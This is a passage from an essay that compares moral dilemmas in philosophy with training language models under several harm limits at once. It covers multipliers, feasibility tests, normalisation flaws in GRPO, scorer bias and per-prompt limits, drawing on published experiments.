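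The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how little this helps someone facing a dilemma. A defence lawyer must keep her client's confidences and must also be candid with the court. The two duties are compatible in a world where clients never commit perjury, but knowing this doesn't help her when her own client lies on the stand. Marcus's definition doesn't answer the two derivations either. It shows that a moral code can be coherent and still produce dilemmas, but someone who accepts Mary's two duties, agglomeration and "ought implies can" still contradicts herself.

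Harm limits can likewise be feasible in one set of circumstances and infeasible in another. Suppose a share $s$ of requests for addresses are like the original one, where disclosing and withholding each do a harm of 1. In the rest, the person has made the address public, and disclosing it does neither harm. If the model discloses the address in a fraction $p$ of the hard cases and in all of the easy ones, the average harms are

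$$J_1 = s\,p, \qquad J_2 = s\,(1-p)$$

The two harm rates sum to $s$, the share of hard requests, so a policy can meet both limits of 0.3 if and only if $s$ is at most 0.6. When half the requests are hard, any $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6 meets both. If the share later rises to 70%, a model with $p = 0.5$ exceeds each limit by 0.05, although neither the model nor the limits have changed.

Some sets of limits cannot be met together under any mix of prompts. An example is a requirement that at most 30% of responses contain an address and at most 30% lack one. Only limits like these correspond to the foxhunter's principles.

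Marcus's test is stricter than feasibility, because it allows no conflict in *any* circumstance of the imagined world. Here it would require $s$ to be zero.

### Where the translation breaks down

A harm limit applies to a policy's average, while a duty usually applies to a single act. Mary's promise is about one evening, and she can't keep it by being at the airport on 70% of evenings. A privacy limit of 0.3 implies nothing about whether the model ought to disclose a particular address to a particular user, so $A$ and $B$ in the derivations can't stand for single responses.

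They can stand for two acts by the developer, "release a policy from $\Pi_1$" and "release a policy from $\Pi_2$". The developer can do either, but not both with a single model. This is the most faithful version of the translation, but it makes the conflict easier to escape, because the developer may be able to release no model at all, an option that isn't in either set.

"Can" also means something different for harm limits than it does for Vranas, who takes it to mean that the agent has both the ability and the opportunity. Saying that a limit can be met means only that some available policy meets it, whether or not training would find that policy.

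Despite these differences, infeasible training shows at least that a procedure can respond to incompatible demands indefinitely, and in an orderly way, without contradiction. The limits act as pressures on the policy, and pressures, like van Fraassen's commands, are neither true nor false. So incompatible demands need not make an agent's behaviour incoherent or leave it unable to act.

Conflict between the demands is not evidence that they are obligations. A heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 18 can work against each other indefinitely in the same room, though neither has a duty.

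Training also doesn't favour one way out of the derivations over another, because the update rule would run the same way whichever of the principles about obligation were true. It may seem to support Williams, since it applies pressure towards meeting each limit without requiring that both be met together. But a multiplier also keeps rising when a single limit is impossible to meet, as with the car that is too close to the obstacle to stop. If persistent pressure were a sign of obligation, that case would be evidence against "ought implies can", which would support Lemmon.

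## Does the conflict lie in the situation or in the specification?

A training run can end with a limit exceeded for several reasons, only one of which resembles a moral dilemma. Suppose a model trained under the two address limits still exceeds them both. Every possible response may either disclose the address or leave the person unwarned, in which case the conflict lies in the situation. But there may be another response, in which the model itself passes on the warning. If so, the limits may be too tight to allow even that response, the model may be unable to pass warnings on reliably, or the training procedure may have failed to teach it to do so when it could have learned.

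### Four causes and a test for each

To tell these causes apart, a developer can sample prompts on which the model does harm, ask people to write the best response they can to each, and score those responses with the cost models from training.

| Cause | In the address example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Every response discloses the address or leaves the person unwarned | People free to write anything find no response that avoids both harms |
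| The thresholds | Passing the warning on does harms of 0.1 and 0.2, but both limits are 0.05 | People find acceptable responses, but these score above the limits |
| The model's ability | The model often garbles the warning or sends it to the wrong person | Acceptable responses score within the limits, but the model can't produce them even after training on examples |
| The optimiser | The model could learn to pass warnings on, but the run never gets there | Another training method, from the same starting model, meets the limits |

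These tests are more conclusive when they succeed than when they fail. One policy that meets all the limits proves that they are feasible, but a harmless response may exist even if nobody can think of it. Ruling one out requires an argument that covers every response, such as a certificate of infeasibility.

If training succeeds after the developer loosens the limits, that alone doesn't show that the thresholds were at fault, because some policy can always meet limits that are loose enough. The developer also has to look at the responses that the looser limits allow. In the original address example, limits of 0.5 are feasible, yet every request still ends in one of the harms. If the model can pass the warning on, limits of 0.1 and 0.2 are feasible too, and everyone gets an acceptable response.

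If the thresholds are too tight, whoever set them made a mistake, much like someone who makes a second promise that is incompatible with the first. If the model lacks the ability to meet them, that is a reason to use a different model or to keep this one away from the task. If the optimiser failed, that is a reason to train again. None of these cases gives the model two duties that nobody could fulfil together.

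### Oscillating multipliers

Li and colleagues use a problem with one prompt and two answers to show that multipliers can swing without settling, even when the limit is easy to meet. The first answer earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. The limit allows the model to give the first answer at most 30% of the time. The starting model already gives it exactly that often and is the best policy within the limit, so training could succeed by changing nothing. But with step sizes of 0.6, the standard updates swing around this solution and never reach it.

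A short calculation shows why. Let $x$ be the distance of the policy's log-odds from their best value and $m$ the distance of the multiplier from its own. If each responds to the other's previous value, then near the solution

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta(\beta x + m), \qquad m \leftarrow m + 0.21\,\eta\, x$$

where 0.21 is $0.3 \times 0.7$, the rate at which the probability changes with the log-odds. Each update multiplies the size of the swings by $\sqrt{1 - \beta\eta + 0.21\eta^2}$. With Li and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.05 and a step size $\eta$ of 0.6, that factor is about 1.02, so small swings grow. With a step size below about 0.24 the factor is less than 1 and they die away.

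A developer can therefore check by training again with smaller steps. Swings caused by the step size shrink or disappear. If the limits cannot all be met, the multipliers still grow, but more slowly. A developer can also average each violation over many updates. If the policy is swinging around a solution that meets the limits, each average is zero or less. In the address example, both averages stay at 0.2 whether or not the policy swings.

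Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful under a single limit on harm, using deliberately large step sizes. The standard method ended with degraded safety. Their method, which replaces the latest measured violation $g_t$ with the forecast $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, met the limit. Both runs used the same starting model, limit and prompts, so the optimiser caused the failure.

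### A weight near its maximum

A multiplier can also climb steadily because it no longer influences the policy. This can happen in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method that samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. The result is called the advantage, and training makes responses with high advantages more likely.

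Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compare two ways to add limits. The simple way combines the reward and the costs into one weighted score, then normalises that score within the group. Their analysis shows that a component with weight $\lambda_j$ then has an effective weight of

$$\frac{\lambda_j\, \sigma_j}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that component within the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the combined score. So the weights that the multipliers set are not the weights that the policy responds to.

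For example, suppose a driving model must stay on the road, and training gives this limit a weight of 0.99 and the reward for progress a weight of 0.01. In a group where every sampled route stays on the road, the penalty is the same for all of them and cancels out. Only the differences in progress remain, at a hundredth of their original size. The standard deviation has shrunk by the same factor, so dividing by it restores the differences to full size. Training then reinforces progress in that group as strongly as if there were no limit.

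Girgis and colleagues instead normalise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the weights, so a weight of 0.01 stays 0.01. They compared the two calculations on a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's route from images and text. The model had three limits, each requiring 99% compliance: avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area, and driving in the right direction. They normalised the multipliers and the reward's weight so that together they summed to one.

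With the simple calculation, the weight on the drivable area approached its maximum of 1 and the weight on the reward approached zero. Yet compliance stayed below 99% throughout training, and the car's progress, which is part of the reward, kept rising for much of the run. With separate normalisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps and the model met the limit in training. The table gives the share of 450 real test scenes in which each model complied, and a progress score between 0 and 1.

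| Model | Drivable area | No at-fault collision | Right direction | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before constrained training | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.978 | 0.836 |
| Combined, then normalised | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.987 | 0.868 |
| Normalised separately | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.989 | 0.796 |
| PPO, an older algorithm, with multipliers | 0.891 | 0.986 | 0.994 | 0.721 |

The second run shows that the drivable-area limit could be met, at least on the training scenes. A developer who saw only the first run might have concluded that it was impossible. A weight near its maximum is therefore evidence of infeasibility only once the developer has checked that the weight still affects the policy.

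Compliance of 92.8% on the test scenes also does not show that 99% is unattainable. Harder scenes were chosen for this test, and a model can meet a limit on the scenes it trained on without meeting it on new ones. A rule-based planner with access to information that the model lacks stayed in the drivable area in 98.8% of the test scenes. Running this planner is a rough version of the best-response test, and the result suggests that few of these scenes force a car off the road.

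Around step 2,500 of the better run, when the model was meeting the drivable-area limit, it suddenly did worse on collisions. The weight on collisions then rose sharply and the weight on the drivable area fell. Girgis and colleagues see this as the method working as intended, by shifting weight to whichever limit needs it. But a model might also meet two limits in turn because it can't meet both at once. A single saved version of the model that met all three limits would show that they can be met together on the training scenes.

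Han found the same flaw in a case that is easier to explain. For harmful requests, Han's reward is one minus the harm score, and the penalty subtracts the multiplier times the same harm score. The multiplier therefore only enlarges the differences between responses, and normalisation cancels that effect. In three runs, the multiplier on harmful help rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the rate of harmful help on test prompts was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% for training without limits. Han's successful runs corrected both this flaw and the scorer's bias.

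The flaw can also cause a limit to be enforced too strictly. Girgis and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. Each limit allowed a violation rate of 1%. With the simple calculation, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, the agent used more of the allowed 1% and trained more stably.

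### What the model is able to do

Whether a limit can be met also depends on the model. Girgis and colleagues trained three sizes of model to solve grade-school maths problems in as few words as possible. One limit set a minimum rate of correct answers, and two others required the right format and a whole-number answer 99% of the time. They set a lower minimum for the smaller models, because there may be no policy that meets a target beyond a model's capability.

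| Parameters | Correct answers required in training | Correct on test problems | Correct on test problems with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

All the models met their targets on the training problems, but larger models had higher targets, so the table doesn't isolate ability. The smallest model might have done somewhat better on the test with a higher target. Still, a limit of 95% that suits the largest model may well be infeasible for the smallest. That wouldn't be a dilemma, because each of these problems has a correct answer.

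The last column shows why a model's ability is hard to separate from the effect of its training method. The model with 3 billion parameters solved 64.2% of the test problems after training with PPO and 80.2% after training with another method. A developer who had tried only PPO could easily have mistaken a weakness of the method for a limit of the model. A training run gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and that bound may be far below the model's actual ability.

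How "ought implies can" applies also depends on who is meant to act. If the smallest model can't meet a limit, the developer may still be able to meet it by using the largest. Any duty here more plausibly falls on the developer, to choose a suitable model, than on the small model, to do what it can't.

Sometimes the model lacks information rather than skill. Because the nurse and the poisoner type the same question, no policy can keep both harmful help and wrongful refusal below 10%, as a certificate proves. If the model knew who was asking, it could avoid both harms by helping the nurse and refusing the poisoner. The model is therefore more like an uncertain agent than like Sophie, whose conflict would remain even if she knew everything.

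A certificate therefore doesn't by itself show that the conflict lies in the situation. A developer can check by adding true information to the prompt, such as the user's profession or purpose, and seeing whether a harmless response becomes available. In the address example none does, because even with full information about who is in danger and why, the model still has to disclose the address or withhold it, unless the developer gives it another way to deliver the warning.

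### Thresholds and faulty scores

Some limits are too low for any policy to meet, such as a limit of 0.01 on a cost that is at least 0.02 for every response. Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting from each cost its lowest possible value, so that zero is the best attainable score. This makes each limit easier to set on its own. But a policy may still be unable to meet several limits together, because the response with the lowest cost of one kind may have a high cost of another.

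A scorer that overstates the rate of a harm by $b$ unintentionally tightens the limit, because a limit of $\varepsilon$ on the measured rate is a limit of $\varepsilon - b$ on the true rate. Han proves that the multiplier can then settle in only three ways: at a positive value with the true rate at $\varepsilon - b$, at zero because the true rate is already below $\varepsilon - b$, or at its cap because the true rate is still above it.

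Han also ran the comparison a developer would need to find the fault. With the miscalibrated scorer and both limits at 10%, the model's responses to test prompts were harmful 12.7% of the time, barely less than the 13.3% without any limits. When Han raised the refusal limit to 26% to offset the scorer's 16-point bias, the refusal multiplier settled at zero and the harmful share fell to 9.5%. Removing the refusal limit gave 9.0%, and correcting the scorer gave 7.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

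In these runs, one impossible limit stopped the model from making progress on another that it could meet. Girgis and colleagues warn of the same danger when several constraints compete. So the limit that the model visibly exceeds may not be the one causing the problem. A developer can look for the cause by removing one limit at a time and checking whether the model then meets the others. This won't always identify a single limit. In the address example, removing either limit makes the other feasible.

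A developer can check a scorer for bias by having people or a trusted judge label some of the model's responses, then comparing the labelled rate with the scorer's average. Han found that 200 labels per question were enough to reduce the bias to about 0.01. The labels should come from responses at different stages of training, because the bias can change as the policy does. In Han's runs, the bias changed on harmful help but hardly at all on refusals.

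### Conflicts that averages hide

When limits apply to averages, a training run can also look free of conflict when there is a dilemma. Suppose requests for addresses make up 10% of all prompts, the other prompts carry neither harm, and each average harm has a limit of 0.06. Any disclosure rate $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 then meets both limits, and the multipliers settle. Each request for an address still results in one of the harms, but the training record doesn't show this.

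Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove a general version of this point. An average limit of $\mu$ can hold while a share $\alpha$ of examples exceeds an unacceptable level $\tau$, if $\alpha\tau < \mu$. With an average limit of 0.06 and an unacceptable level of 0.5, that share can be anything below 12%, so all the address requests could exceed the unacceptable level while the average limit still holds.

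They propose limiting the share itself, so that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of examples may exceed $\tau$. Such a limit can expose the conflict. Suppose that at most 4% of prompts may have a privacy harm above 0.3, and at most 4% a failure-to-warn harm above 0.3. Every address request exceeds 0.3 on at least one of the two harms, whatever $p$ is. Address requests make up 10% of prompts, but the two allowances together cover at most 8%, so the model cannot meet both limits. If the allowances were 5% each, it could meet both by always disclosing in one half of the address requests and never in the other, provided it could tell the halves apart. Limits on shares therefore still hide conflicts that are rare enough to fit within the combined allowances.

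In their own experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab instead limit how much less likely a model becomes to give known safe responses when they fine-tune it on a new task. The starting model always meets this limit because it has not changed yet, so the limit can't be infeasible. But whatever harm the starting model already does counts as acceptable.

Several methods besides Safe RLHF have relaxed a limit on every response to a limit on the average, because averages are easier to train with. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists them.

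### Limits on every prompt

Hounie and colleagues show that limits on individual prompts are workable at a modest scale. In their safety experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to stay close to a helpful but unsafe version of itself. The probability of refusing had to be at least $\varepsilon_U$ for every unsafe prompt and at most $\varepsilon_H$ for every safe one. Each training example had its own multiplier.

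These limits reduced the worst violations far more than limits on averages or a fixed penalty did. In a separate task, which ranked passages by how well they answered a query, Hounie and colleagues tightened the average limit, but the large violations remained. The models met the requirement by wide margins on easy examples and still failed on the hard ones.

They also measured how often a learned cost model judged the model's responses to a separate set of safety prompts to be harmless. The last column gives the KL divergence on ordinary instructions, which measures how far training moved the model from the helpful version.

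| Limits | Harmless responses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| On every prompt, strict | 96% | 0.2 |
| On every prompt, with slack at a price of 20 | 77% | 0.12 |
| On every prompt, with slack at a price of 10 | 60% | 0.087 |
| On averages, first setting | 53% | 0.37 |
| On averages, second setting | 78% | 5 |

The results with average limits are imprecise, with a spread of 10 points in the first setting and 30 in the second, compared with 2 for the strict limits. Even so, a developer who saw only the results with average limits might have thought that this model couldn't be much safer without becoming very different from the helpful one. The strict limits did better on both measures. In another test, the model refused every unsafe prompt under either kind of limit, but its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell by 5% with strict limits and 9% with average limits.

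The drop from 96% to 77% and 60% doesn't reveal a conflict either. Training penalizes slack, and Hounie and colleagues deliberately lowered the penalty to see how much closer the model could stay to the helpful version. Slack is useful when a limit is mistaken, for example because someone labelled a harmless prompt as unsafe. But training doesn't distinguish a mislabelled prompt from one where a real duty is hard to fulfil, so it loosens the limit for both.

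The labels also exclude one kind of conflict from the experiment. Each prompt is either safe or unsafe, so it has only one of the two limits on refusal. If the question that the nurse and the poisoner both ask were on both lists, its refusal probability would have to be at least $\varepsilon_U$ and at most $\varepsilon_H$. No policy could meet both limits with $\varepsilon_U$ above $\varepsilon_H$. Without slack, the two multipliers for that prompt would keep growing, so the developer would know which prompt to read. If there were only two limits, each on an average over prompts, a single such prompt would have almost no visible effect.

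Separate multipliers therefore help to find conflicts, but they don't show what causes them. A prompt may have a large multiplier because it has no harmless response, because someone mislabelled it, or because it is difficult for the model. To tell which, someone has to read the prompts with the largest multipliers and try to write better responses.

### Trade-offs between kinds of harm

If harms conflicted often, we would expect methods that reduce one kind to increase another, and there is some evidence of this. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, tested ten methods that make a model safer by changing its internal activations while it answers, without training it. They measured how often each method prevented an unsafe response from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using 200 harmful prompts in each of seven categories.

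One method, SafeSteer, raised the success rate for hateful content from 71.5% to 91% but lowered it for sexual content from 88.5% to 75.5%. Another, K-Steering, raised the rate for violence from 60.5% to 80.5% but lowered it for self-harm from 86.5% to 70%. But four of the ten methods raised the rate in all seven categories, though for one of them the gain on self-harm was only half a percentage point, or one prompt. Wang and colleagues' own method was among the four and raised the average from 72.4% to 92.7%. The trade-offs therefore came from particular methods, not from the categories.

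A more general reason to think so is that all seven categories concern harmful content, so a model that refuses every harmful prompt avoids all of them. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a request combined self-harm with violence. Two methods offered support but then gave dangerous details. Their own method offered support and withheld the details, which shows that a response could avoid both harms.

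Hounie and colleagues report a similar pattern in a model with 1 billion parameters that had to decide when to use software tools. When the limits applied to averages, the model got better at recognising requests it couldn't fulfil but worse at recognising when to ask a follow-up question. Limits on individual examples improved both. The failures here were errors rather than harms, but changing the method again removed the trade-off.

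A real conflict is more likely between harmful help and wrongful refusal. In Wang and colleagues' tests, four methods improved every category, but the simplest of them refused too many safe prompts. It scored only 85% on a set of these prompts, while Wang and colleagues' own method scored 96%. In Han's successful runs, harmful help fell while refusals of 100 legitimate test requests rose from 1.3% to 4%, or by about three requests, and both rates stayed well within their limits. Reducing one harm may therefore slightly increase the other, but these experiments don't show a case where no policy could meet both limits.

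### An experiment that seems to be missing

Experiments that deliberately train a language model under several harm limits known to be impossible to meet together are hard to find. Han's miscalibrated scorer made one limit impossible to meet by accident. The video-game character that had to avoid touching the ground and the agent in the grid of obstacles each faced an impossible limit by design, but neither was a language model.

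Recent methods for training under several harm limits tend to assume that some policy can meet them all. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that the procedure tries, including those it uses only to explore, to satisfy all the harmlessness constraints. There is a good reason for this requirement, since people may inspect or even deploy a model before training is finished. But if no policy satisfies all the constraints, the procedure has no permissible policy to start from.

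The missing experiment would be fairly easy to build. A developer could take a list of unsafe prompts and a list of safe ones, and put some prompts on both. Suppose these shared prompts make up a fraction $q$ of each list, and the model answers them with probability $p$. Even if it handles every other prompt perfectly, its rate of harmful help is $qp$ and its rate of wrongful refusal is $q(1-p)$. These rates add up to $q$, so the model cannot keep both within a limit of 0.1 when $q$ is above 0.2. At $q = 0.1$ it could meet both limits, and at $q = 0.3$ it would exceed them by a total of at least 0.1.

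With Han's step size of 0.5, the sum of the two multipliers at $q = 0.3$ would grow by at least 0.05 per update. Over the 80 updates in Han's runs, that guarantees growth of only 4, and the harm multiplier alone reached about 2 in the runs that succeeded. The experiment would therefore need several hundred updates to distinguish unlimited growth from ordinary convergence. It could also vary the step sizes to test whether they determine which limit is violated, as the calculations for the address example predict.

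These shared prompts would reproduce the case of the nurse and the poisoner, so a model with more information could avoid the conflict. To study something closer to Sophie's choice, a developer would need prompts like the request for the address, and people would have to agree that every available response wrongs someone. Getting that agreement would be much harder than duplicating prompts.
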